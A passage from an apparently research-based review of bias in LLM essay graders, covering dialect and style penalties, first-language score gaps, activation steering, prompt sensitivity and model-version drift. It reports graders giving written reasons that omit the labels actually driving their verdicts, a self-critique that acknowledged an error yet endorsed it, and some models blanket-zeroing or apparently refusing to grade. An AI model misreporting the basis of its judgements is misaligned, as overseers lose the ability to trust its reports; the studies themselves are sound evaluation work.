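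| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, average scores changed by only about a tenth of a point. Only one of the twelve comparisons in those subjects was significant, a 0.40-point loss from Qwen for mathematics answers with non-native phrasing, and one significant result in twelve could be chance.

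A loss of 1.90 points is large compared with what many rubrics would permit. An essay could fairly lose that much only if the rubric gave about a fifth of the marks for style and the essay earned almost none of them.

Llama's penalty for informal essays was also very consistent. Cohen's d, the average loss divided by its standard deviation, was 4.25, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. It was this high partly because the penalty varied so little. Since the scores were whole numbers, these figures imply that at least 16 of the 20 informal essays lost exactly two points.

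### What the instruction may have done

Every call in Jadhav and colleagues' study included the instruction to ignore style, so the study can't show how much the instruction changed the grades. They describe their result as a failure of prompt-based debiasing, and suggest that the models' weights encode the bias too deeply for a prompt to override it. But without the instruction, Llama might have taken four points off informal essays instead of 1.90, in which case the instruction removed about half the penalty. It might also have taken off the same 1.90 points, or fewer. Grading the same 240 answers without the two-sentence instruction would have shown its effect.

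The study shows residual bias, the error that remains with the prompt in place. That error is what matters to a student whose teacher uses a similar prompt. The finding doesn't help a teacher decide whether to keep the instruction, and the study gives no evidence for deleting it.

Rewriting an essay can also change its argument. An equation means the same thing in an answer written in slang, but a casual version of an essay may lose a qualification or give a less precise reason. The researchers wrote all the versions themselves and don't report asking anyone else to check that the arguments were equally strong. If some were weaker, part of the penalty was fair, which could also help explain why essays lost so many more marks than mathematics answers. The researchers attribute that difference to essays requiring more subjective judgement.

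Each average comes from only 20 answers. All the answers were fairly good (the researchers scored them 7 to 10), so the penalty might be different for weak work. The researchers' marks could also be biased, but that wouldn't affect the losses in the table, which compare the same model's scores for different versions of an answer.

Two models with different training both penalised informal essays most and grammar errors least. This pattern is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one model, but both graded essays rewritten by the same researchers, so the rewriting could have caused it.

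### Essays from eleven language backgrounds

Real essays avoid the problem of artificial rewriting, but they differ in quality as well as style. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, studied 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test that many university applicants take. Native speakers of each of 11 languages wrote 1,100 of them. At least two trained people scored every essay, but the public data includes only whether the score was low, medium or high.

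The grader was Gemma 3 27B. Gayed had fine-tuned it for grading by training it further on 480 human-marked essays written for two other essay tasks. It scored each essay from 0 to 5 in half points, using one fixed prompt with the full rubric.

Within every human band, the model gave higher average scores to speakers of European languages (German, French, Italian and Spanish) than to speakers of East Asian languages (Chinese, Japanese and Korean). The gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. Region did not fully predict the scores, though. Hindi speakers did nearly as well as French speakers, Italian speakers were about average, and Arabic speakers were about as far below average as Chinese speakers.

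The table shows how the gap affected speakers of four languages. The last three columns give the share of essays that the model put in the same band as the humans did.

| First language | Essays in the high band (humans) | Agreement on high-band essays | Agreement on medium-band essays | Agreement on all essays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| German | 61.2% | 85.6% | 63.6% | 76.5% |
| French | 41.8% | 79.3% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
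| Korean | 23.0% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 79.2% |
| Japanese | 17.1% | 51.6% | 91.9% | 79.1% |

The model moved 48% of the Japanese speakers' high-band essays down to medium, compared with 14% of the German speakers'. Yet overall agreement, in the last column, is slightly higher for Japanese and Korean speakers. It doesn't reflect the Japanese speakers' lower marks because few of them wrote high-band essays, and the model's low scores rarely put their medium-band essays in the wrong band.

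The same offset made the model look more accurate on weak essays by East Asian-language speakers. It put 66% of their low-band essays in the low band, but only 48% of the low-band essays by European-language speakers. It put almost all the others in the medium band.

### Better essays or a biased grader

Gayed leaves two explanations open. European-language speakers may have written better essays within each band. The high band covers human scores from 4 to 5, so one group could cluster near 5 and another near 4. Or the model's scores may reflect features that come from the writer's first language, such as an essay's organisation or its errors, in ways the rubric doesn't justify.

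We can roughly estimate how much the first explanation could account for by assuming that each regional group's human scores follow a bell curve that fits its share of low, medium and high essays. European-language speakers would then have slightly higher average scores within the medium and high bands. Regression to the mean adds to this, since among essays with the same noisy score, those from a stronger group are probably a little better. The last column below assumes that a fifth of the variance in the human scores is noise.

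| Human band | Gap in the model's scores | Rough gap expected from quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

On these assumptions, quality could explain most of the gap in the high band and about half of it in the other two. If two fifths of the variance were noise, quality could explain nearly all of the gap. This suggests that treating the full 0.3 points as bias would be a mistake, but settling how much of the gap is bias would take the original human scores, or new human scores for a sample of the essays.

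Gayed ruled out the number of training essays by speakers of each language as the cause. The 480 essays included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, but the model scored Korean speakers below average and Spanish speakers above it. The human marks that the model learned from could still be biased.

In an earlier study that Gayed discusses, Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on essays from the same collection by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. Their model gave all four groups higher marks than the human markers did, and the largest difference was for German speakers. The German result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Gemma, although the shared essays and human marks could still be the cause.

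Neither result shows how an ordinary model with a carefully written prompt would grade, because both graders were fine-tuned models. Gayed also used the same prompt throughout, so his study can't show whether an instruction to ignore first-language features would narrow the gap.

### Can a grader tell who wrote an essay?

A grader can be biased against a group without recognising its members, by penalising features that are more common in their writing. Recognising them might make the bias worse, for example if the grader expects less from second-language writers.

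Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested this with GPT-4o and 5,592 argumentative essays by American school students. GPT-4o predicted each writer's gender and first-language background from the essay alone, and scored the essay from 1 to 6 in a separate session. The scoring prompt contained the rubric and three marked examples, and the researchers averaged the scores from five wordings of the prompt.

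GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only 8% of essays and answered "uncertain" for the rest. It guessed whether the writer was a native speaker of English for 99% of essays, and those guesses were right 82% of the time on average across the six essay tasks.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because 90% of the students were native speakers. Always answering "native" would have been right more often than GPT-4o on five of the six tasks. On the task about summer projects, only 26 of the 875 writers were non-native, and GPT-4o made about 115 mistakes, so more than four in five of the students it called non-native must have been native speakers. It may have been responding to weak or unpolished writing as much as to second-language writing. The exception was the task about distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, compared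 with 75% for always answering "native".

Among students whose language background GPT-4o had guessed correctly, its mean absolute error in scoring was 0.21 points larger for non-native writers than for native ones. Among the other students, it was 0.04 points smaller for non-native writers.

This fits the idea that recognising a second-language writer distorts the score, but language mistakes would explain it more simply. The non-native writers whom GPT-4o recognised probably made more noticeable mistakes than those it missed. These mistakes could have affected both the guess and the score, without the guess influencing the score.

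A larger error also doesn't necessarily mean a lower mark, and Yang, Raković and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4o was too harsh or too generous to these students. Two thirds of the non-native writers answered the distance learning question, so the overall result depends heavily on one essay task.

Gender made little difference to the scores. Yang, Raković and colleagues also cite Yancey and colleagues (2023), who found no significant difference in GPT-4's scoring bias by gender or first language. So the evidence that models mark second-language writers unfairly is mixed, and any bias may depend on the essay task and the model.

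Yang, Raković and colleagues did not test a prompt that might reduce the bias, but they suggest including marked examples by students from different backgrounds. A high-scoring example with typical second-language mistakes, for instance, might help by showing that such mistakes don't rule out a high mark.

### Dialects and the question of correct English

A dialect has its own rules, so what looks like an error in one variety of English can be correct in another. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba had GPT-4 rate the professionalism of four news texts from 1 to 10, each in a Standard English version and a Nigerian English version. GPT-4 gave the Nigerian versions lower scores and described some local features as "informalities" or "errors".

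The example covers only four texts and GPT-4, which is now an old model, but it shows that whether a penalty is permitted can depend on the course. Nigerian English is the usual variety in the country's national news, so a journalism course in Lagos might accept these features while a course in London might treat them as errors. If a prompt specifies only "correct English", it leaves the choice of standard to the grader. Naming the accepted varieties would at least make the course's standard clear, though Agbeleoba compared versions of the texts, not prompts, and so did not test this.

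Most of the other dialect research measures what models associate with a *writer*, not how they mark the writing. In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Smith (2026) interviewed Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji about one such experiment. Abdullah and Orji gave ten open-weight models sentences with the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, then measured how strongly each model associated the speaker with words such as "reliable" or "irresponsible".

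Dal News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) reports that the researchers used 260 groups of sentences and had the models judge the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, producing over half a million observations. They included the Nigerian varieties because earlier comparisons of Standard American and African American English could not separate a reaction to race from a reaction to a dialect's low prestige. They found that the models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. The experiment varied the dialect and the social setting but not the instructions, so it doesn't show whether a warning would help.

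Abdullah told Smith that ordinary tests of a model's output miss this bias because it lies in the probabilities the model gives to words. But a grader's final score is an output, and a slight bias against the writer may or may not change it. These results don't measure dialect bias in graders, but they are a reason to test for it.

### Two prompt choices that can increase dialect bias

Some of this research compares ways of presenting the text to the model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses tweets that express the same thing in Standard American and African American English. Models rated the tweet writers' traits, seeing either one tweet at a time or both versions together. Bias was stronger when they saw both together.

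This could matter for graders that choose the better of two answers, because they compare the answers directly, including any difference in dialect. The effect on marks might be smaller, though, because judging an essay is different from rating someone's character.

Another choice is whether to tell the model about the writer's background. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested models both with text in dialect and with a label that identified the writer as a dialect speaker. It found negative associations in both cases, and the label increased the bias more than the dialect did. The paper notes that earlier work had found little bias when a prompt explicitly mentioned people's demographic group, so the effect of a label may depend on the group.

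This complicates the idea of telling the grader that the writers are learning English, which seemed a promising fix for the harsh grammar marks in Kucia and colleagues' study. That information could lead to a fairer standard or bring in a stereotype. A teacher could leave out the label and name the errors to excuse, for example with "Do not take off marks for missing articles."

Dialect bias can also enter a model's training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues compared how reward models treat paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English, and report biases against African American Language. If a reward model gives a dialect lower scores, training on those scores could teach another model to avoid that dialect, even when users write in it.

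### Removing names

Teachers often hide students' names when they mark by hand, and it takes little effort to hide them from a model grader too. Jadhav and colleagues cite research in which models gave different advice depending on the name in a scenario, and ranked job applicants differently depending on the race and gender their names suggested. Those studies aren't about marking, but a name isn't evidence of an essay's quality, so there is little reason to give it to the grader.

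Removing names would not have closed the gaps in the essay studies above, because neither study's prompt included the writer's name. Gayed's grader received the rubric, the essay task and the essay. The graders in the rewriting experiment received the subject, the question, the answer and the instructions. The differences in marks therefore came from the text.

The text is much harder to anonymise. A teacher could delete any mention of the writer's country or school, but the grammar and choice of words would remain, and removing those would mean rewriting the essay. If the rubric gives marks for writing, a rewrite would remove part of what the grader is supposed to assess. Even if only content counts, a rewrite could make a vague argument clearer than the student made it.

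## Why naming a bias in the prompt may not remove it

Jadhav and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the grader to ignore writing style, but informal essays still lost marks. They suspect that the cause is the training text. Most of it is formal, and the informal part comes largely from forums and social media, so a model may learn to treat casual writing as a sign of poor work. They think this association is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed during use, and that a prompt can't fully override it.

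### The argument from weights

In its strongest form, the argument has three premises:

1. Training stored the bias in the weights.
2. A prompt doesn't change the weights.
3. A prompt can't change behaviour that comes from the weights.

If all three were true, no prompt could remove the bias. The first is plausible, although Jadhav and colleagues didn't examine any training text. The second describes how these models work.

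The third is false. A score depends on the weights, the prompt and the essay, and everything a model does comes from its weights, including following instructions. Mistral Small 24B graded the computer vision exam fairly well, but with the same weights and a strict persona it gave almost everyone zero. Warning graders about fake citations also corrected many of the errors they made without the warning. Knowing that a bias is in the weights is therefore little help in predicting whether an instruction can offset it. One has to measure that for each bias and each model.

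An instruction may indeed offset an association without erasing it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, found something similar outside grading. They gave Gemma 3 12B pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model treated both groups alike, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, differed between them. When the researchers added the average difference to the activations at a middle layer, nearly all the targeted decisions reversed.

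In that experiment, the researchers added 5 to 40 times the average difference. The result shows the effect of a large change, but the difference at its natural size may have no effect. The model's even-handedness also came from its training rather than from a prompt.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) used prompts with anti-bias instructions for hiring decisions, which is closer to what a teacher does when writing a warning into a prompt. When the prompts also included realistic details about the employer, gaps of up to 7.6% between groups appeared. Editing the models' activations usually brought the gaps below 2.5%.

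### Facts that a warning doesn't contain

Suppose two university departments mark the same essay, and one gives it 58 and the other 66. Both use the same grader and the same prompt, which contains nothing about either department. If the grader returns a mark *m*, its two errors satisfy

$$
|m - 58| + |m - 66| \ge 8
$$

Suppose the right mark for an essay is 58 in one department and 66 in the other. A mark of 62 is four points too high for the first and four too low for the second, while a mark of 58 is right for the first but eight too low for the second. Randomness doesn't help, because the two errors add up to at least eight points for every mark the grader might return. A bias warning such as "mark fairly" doesn't help either, because it is worded the same in both departments.

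This is arithmetic, so it holds for any grader, but how much of a real grader's error it explains is a separate question. Habibullah and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B gave an average of 19.8 on the computer vision exam, against a human average of 25.3, and 40.5 on the machine learning exam, against a human average of 30.9. Telling it to be more generous would have helped on the first exam and hurt on the second. Both prompts contained a rubric and a reference solution, but no information about how generously the local markers applied them.

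Marked local examples can supply that fact. On the machine learning exam, two worked examples per question cut Qwen3-Coder-30B's mean absolute error from 11.12 marks to 5.84. A Gemini model marked those examples, but the method still depends on human marking, because only a comparison with human marks could show that the Gemini model's marks were close to them.

A grader may also be unable to judge the work, and a warning won't change that. When a model chooses its own wrong answer to a maths problem, it may look like self-preference, but the model may just be unable to tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by using stand-ins of matched capability. With this control, measured self-preference on one set of maths problems fell by 98.76% on average. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, 7 of 11 models still showed a significant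 preference for their own answers, so the bias is real in some cases.

Missing information can't explain the penalty for informal essays, though, because the prompt did specify that informal language should not lower the mark.

### Before or after the verdict

Another possibility is that the grader gets the instruction at the wrong time. In the citation test by Yin and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 errors in 500 verdicts with the plain prompt. A bias warning before the verdict corrected 62 of those errors (58.5%), while self-critique after the verdict corrected only 28 (26.4%). Self-critique didn't change any correct verdicts to wrong ones, and the accuracy figures imply that the warning changed about three.

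The critic often noticed the problem and dismissed it. One question was what link Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The correct answer, worded hesitantly, was that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The wrong one was that Wakefield had documented a link in a 1998 paper. Claude chose the wrong answer. As critic, it then wrote that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but still called the verdict unbiased, reasoning that the chosen answer addressed the question more directly.

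Yin and colleagues conclude that a warning works by making the grader discount citations before it forms a judgement, whereas a critic has to work out afterwards why the grader chose as it did. That may be right, but the two prompts differed in more than timing:

- The critic had to answer "No" in ambiguous cases, and the Wakefield verdict is just such a case.
- The critic had to decide whether the verdict was biased, which is harder than deciding which answer is true.
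- The warning told the grader not to penalise answers for lacking citations or sounding unsure, which described the correct answers in this test almost exactly.

Timing also can't be the whole explanation, because self-critique did better than the warning against length bias in all three models. A fairer test would give the grader the warning after its first verdict and ask it to choose again. Until someone runs that test, the timing explanation is a hypothesis.

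### Instructions that contradict each other

A warning can also fail because another part of the prompt conflicts with it. The best evidence comes from the computer vision exam, where Habibullah and colleagues tried a strict persona. The persona banned partial credit, but the prompt also listed marks for each part of a task.

A comparison of 19 models showed three patterns of failure, which can be told apart by checking whether students who got zero on the first exam question still earned marks on the second.

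| Pattern | Models | First question | Students with zero there who earned marks on the second |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Blanket zeroing | 5 | 63% to 100% of students got zero | 0% to 15% |
| Selective zeroing | 5 | 24% to 77% got zero | 51% to 77% |
| Uniform severity | 9 | 0% to 5% got zero | Too few zeros to matter |

Only giving zero to some answers and not others suggests a conflict between instructions. Giving zero to every answer looks like a refusal to grade, and marking every answer severely is ordinary harshness. The researchers read the written reasons of two models that gave zeros selectively. Among answers given zero on the first question, 20% of one model's reasons and 43% of the other's listed partial credit. In the most extreme case, both human markers gave the answer 12 out of 12, while the model listed 10 marks in its reasons but entered a score of 0. It seems to have followed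 the rubric in its reasons and the persona in its score.

Removing the list of marks raised MAE in all five models that the researchers tested this way. If conflict were the cause, the removal should have lowered MAE, because it took away one side of the conflict. Two of the models had shown uniform severity, so there was no clear prediction for them from the conflict account. The other three had zeroed selectively, and their MAE rose by 1.40, 5.92 and 6.42 marks. Under the neutral prompt, the same removal changed MAE by less than one mark.

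Habibullah and colleagues also suggest that the list of marks had been keeping scores above zero by giving the model subtotals to add up. They point out that the rubric stayed in the prompt, so removing the list weakened the conflict without ending it. They admit that the account's clearest prediction failed and describe the mechanism as "classified rather than explained".

A similar conflict could weaken a bias warning if, for example, the model is told to ignore style but the rubric requires polished prose for the top band. Rewriting the rubric would be a sensible precaution, but this experiment didn't test that.

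### Ignoring what the grader has already read

To undo a penalty for informal language, a grader would need some idea of the grade it would have given the same argument in formal language. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether models can make this kind of adjustment. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They also asked for each decision with race and gender removed, which showed what the model would have decided without them.

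The table shows the average distance between a model's answer and its blinded answer, measured in the log-odds of a yes. Zero would mean that race and gender had no effect on the model's answers.

| Added instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

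Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, even though the average gaps between groups mostly shrank. Some corrections overshot. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67 with no instruction, but favoured women by 1.95 when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

Some of the extra distance may come from adding any instruction, since the blinded prompts had none. The result also concerns loan decisions rather than essay marks. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a smaller average gap between groups means individual students are getting the marks they would have received without the bias.

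Christian and Mazor's remedy is to send the request, without the biasing details, to a fresh copy of the model. That works for a stated race or gender, but not for a writing style, because style can't simply be deleted from the text.

### Style as evidence of quality

Careful wording and careful thinking often go together, so a grader may use style as evidence of how good an argument is. A grader told to ignore style could then make no separate deduction for slang but still rate the argument itself as weaker. If its judgement of the argument depends on style in this way, removing the effect of style would also disturb legitimate judgements.

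Researchers can look for entanglement with steering, which means adding a pattern of numbers to a model's activations and seeing how the score changes. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) did this with 25 open-weight models and answers from a Taiwanese test of English. They had another model damage good answers on one criterion at a time, for example by worsening only the grammar, and recorded how the activations changed. In the longer writing tasks, the patterns for different criteria were partly distinct. But the researchers found no sign of a separate control for grammar, since when they steered an answer with damaged grammar, the grammar pattern moved the score only about 2% more than a pattern for some other criterion did.

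This fits the halo effect, and it suggests that the instruction "ignore the grammar" may have nothing specific to act on. But these were base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, so we can't tell from them how a commercial grader responds to a warning. Each pattern also came from only 5 to 12 pairs of answers.

In *Breaking the Mirror*, Llama 3.1 8B compared its own summaries with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided which were better. Reminding Llama about self-preference corrected none of its unjustified choices. The steering patterns that corrected 97% of them also overturned between 47% and 93% of the cases where Llama had rightly preferred its own summary. Entanglement would produce this result, but so would a pattern that pushed Llama towards the other model's summary regardless of quality.

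Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) present evidence against strong entanglement in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They added misleading cues to answers, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Notes like this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers then found activation patterns that accompanied such drops. Adding a pattern to the model's activations for an answer without a cue lowered the score, and subtracting it for an answer with the cue largely restored the score. Random patterns of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

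These patterns lay outside the main directions in which the activations varied from answer to answer. If the model had just mistaken the cue for poor content, one would expect more overlap. Xu, Li and colleagues claim only that the patterns are enough to change the score, and leave open whether the model normally uses them. Several of their cues were labels attached to an answer, which may be easier to separate from its quality than slang that runs through every sentence, so the entanglement of writing style with quality remains a hypothesis.

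When the same study tested a stricter prompt on a small scale, the average score fell from about 8.5 to about 5.5, but negative cues still lowered scores far more than positive cues raised them. The prompt didn't name the cues, so the test doesn't show whether warning graders about the bias would remove it.

### What a grader's written reasons reveal

A teacher can tell from the grader's reasons whether a warning has worked only if those reasons are faithful. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects the features that determined the verdict. A rationalised explanation sounds convincing but cites other features.

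In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a label-swapping test like the one in *The Silent Judge* on six graders, using pairs of factual answers and pairs of stories. They measured how much the verdicts changed when the two answers swapped labels, such as 1950 and 2025, and how often the graders mentioned the label in their reasons.

| Grader | Label | Material | Shift in verdicts (percentage points) | Reasons mentioning the label |
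|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

Claude and GPT-4o never mentioned a label that changed many of their verdicts. Gemma mentioned the date in almost half its reasons but still favoured the recent answers. Qwen often mentioned ethnicity, which had almost no effect on its choices. So whether a grader mentions a label doesn't reliably show whether the label affected its verdicts.

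The format may have made the graders' reasons less informative. The graders chose first and then gave a brief reason, so the reason couldn't have influenced the choice, and a brief reason leaves a lot out. The models are also fairly old. A newer grader that reasons at length before choosing might reveal more, but Marioriyad and colleagues didn't test one.

If graders' reasons are often unfaithful, self-critique has a further weakness, because a critic that relies on them may examine the wrong cause. Activations may be better evidence. Xu, Li and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict from Llama 3.1 8B's activations whether a misleading cue would lower its score. Given one answer whose score fell and one whose score didn't, both from kinds of questions it hadn't been trained on, the formula told them apart 82% of the time. A language model given only the text did so 63% of the time,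 and guessing would give 50%.

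## Whether a prompt that works carries over to other models, versions and institutions

A teacher who finds a good grading prompt has usually tested it with one model on one set of essays. By next term the provider may have replaced the model, and a colleague at another university may want to use the prompt. Strict wording that severely worsened some models' marking of one exam improved their marking of another, so the teachers can't assume the prompt will work in either case.

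### Twenty-seven prompts at three universities

*Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (2026) is the most direct test of whether a prompt that works carries over. Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, who also found bunched marks in their study of university assignments, had three models mark 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three UK universities. They varied three parts of the prompt, with three options for each.

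| Part of the prompt | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | None | Short description of each grade band | Full rubric |
| Calibration | None | Usual spread of marks | Usual spread, plus a warning about bunching |
| Strategy | Give a mark directly | Assess three qualities, then give a mark | Choose a grade band, then a mark within it |

The combinations make 27 prompts, and each model marked every essay with each of them. Error was measured by root mean squared error (RMSE), which resembles MAE but gives large errors more weight. The next table shows the share of the variation among a model's 27 RMSEs that each part of the prompt explained, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

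| Grader | Criteria | Calibration | Strategy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% (29–78) | Not significant | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4 | Not significant | Not significant | 35% (8–60) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not significant | 24% (3–48) | 32% (6–56) |

Corsi and colleagues conclude that no universal prompt recipe exists. The evidence that Gemini differs from GPT and Claude is fairly good. The evidence that GPT and Claude differ from each other is weaker, since their shares for strategy are almost the same. Calibration had a significant effect for Claude but not for GPT, but that alone doesn't establish that the two models differ, and the paper gives no figures for the non-significant effects.

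These percentages also don't show how large the errors were. The paper gives the best and worst results at each university to show this, along with the RMSE from giving everyone the average human mark as a baseline.

| University | Best RMSE | Worst RMSE | Average mark for everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 5.84 (Gemini) | 10.94 (Claude) | 6.95 |
| B | 9.74 (GPT) | 13.89 (Gemini) | 11.44 |
| C | 6.40 (Gemini) | 10.19 (Claude) | 7.02 |

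The worst combinations did three or four marks worse than the baseline at A and C, and the best beat it by only 0.6 to 1.7 marks. At every university the best and worst results came from different models, so the gap of four or five marks between them reflects the choice of model as well as the prompt.

Gemini's results show how poorly a prompt can carry over between universities. Its best prompt at University A combined the full rubric, the usual spread, the warning and a direct mark. At University B, the worst result overall came from Gemini with the same options except the warning.

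### Why the best of 27 looks better than it is

Corsi and colleagues caution that they chose the best prompt and measured its error on the same essays. Suppose all 27 prompts have a true RMSE of 7 marks, but their measured RMSEs on a small set of essays vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest of the 27 would then be about 6 and the highest about 8, each about two standard deviations from the true value. That is a gap of two marks between equally good prompts. On new essays, both would have a measured RMSE of about 7.

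Usually some prompts really are better. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers this case. If the prompts' true errors have a standard deviation of *s*, and chance adds *e*, the winner looks better than it is by an average of

$$
\kappa \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}
$$

where κ grows with the number of prompts. It is about 1.0 for 4 prompts, 1.8 for 16 and 2.0 for 27. With 27 prompts and *e* = 0.5, the winner's lead over the average prompt divides up like this:

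| True spread between prompts (*s*) | Measured lead | Real lead | Luck |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

Only luck that affects some prompts more than others matters here. A set of essays that is unusually hard to mark raises the error of all 27 prompts and doesn't favour any of them.

Chance affects the results more when the set of essays is small. The 153 essays average about 50 per university, but University A seems to have had only 27, because its results match fractions of that number. Its best combination put 74.1% of essays in the same grade band as the human marker (20 of 27), and its worst put 48.1% (13 of 27).

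Hu and Tang measured the effect in experiments where Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. When the rewrite to keep was chosen using 16 items, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new ones. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These weren't grading tasks, but choosing a grading prompt by its score on a sample inflates that score in the same way.

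Choosing between prompts can lead to overfitting even though the model's weights don't change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from the person's choice of prompt. When there are too few marked essays to set some aside for a final test, one option is to split them many times, each time choosing a prompt on one part and testing it on the other, and then average the results. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, develop a version of this for a fixed shortlist of prompts. It estimates how well the procedure for choosing a prompt performs on new work, rather than how well one particular chosen prompt does.

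### The chosen prompts on the rest of the essays

Corsi and colleagues set aside another 611 essays for later. The team's project report, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, describes something close to a test on them. The team applied each model's best prompt from the 153 essays to the whole collection of 761, so they had already used about a fifth of the essays to choose the prompts. The table gives results for the three models' combined marks, weighted towards the more accurate models.

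| University | Same grade band as human | Average difference in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The numbers of essays suggest that University A is Cambridge, B is Manchester Metropolitan and C is Nottingham. If so, agreement on the grade band fell from 74% to 63% at Cambridge and from 42% to 35% at Manchester Metropolitan, and rose from 50% to 53% at Nottingham. I would expect agreement to fall after the best performers had been selected, but the earlier figures are for single models and the later ones for a combination, so I wouldn't read much into the exact sizes of the changes.

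OpRaise applied only the winning prompts to the full collection, so its results don't show how much of the gap between good and bad prompts was luck.

University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* reports that the researchers suspect the results differ between universities because the ranges of marks do. Cambridge's range was the narrowest, which makes it easier to land in the right band. But a narrow range normally lowers a rank correlation, and Cambridge's correlation was the highest, so something else must be involved, possibly the type of assessment. All the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams and all the Manchester Metropolitan ones were coursework, so the data can't separate the effect of the university from that of the format.

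### Borrowing a prompt tuned for another model

Two studies outside grading took prompts optimised for one model and tested them on others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) used chess puzzles and found that the borrowed prompt helped in 31 of 49 pairs of models, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested whether models could tell if one statement follows from another, and found that borrowed prompts lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average across 11 models. A borrowed prompt is therefore worth trying, but it needs to be tested on the new model.

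The choice of model may also not carry over from one exam to another. Across the 17 open-weight models that Habibullah and colleagues ran on both exams with a neutral prompt, error on one exam had almost no rank correlation with error on the other (−0.07). Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, for example, was among the weakest on the computer vision exam but statistically tied for best on the machine learning exam.

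### New versions of the same model

Grading can change even when a teacher keeps the same prompt, because the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the 977 Portuguese essays, using the same prompt for both. Signed bias is in points out of 1,000.

| Change of version | Signed bias | Correlation | QWK |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | −101 → −56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
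| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −56 → −189 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −127 → −147 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | −148 → −23 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | +30 → −40 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

Severity shifted by more than chance would explain in all five cases, and by as much as 133 points. The direction wasn't predictable. Sonnet's grading became more generous with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with 4.6, equally good essays would score about three quarters of a standard deviation lower in the second year.

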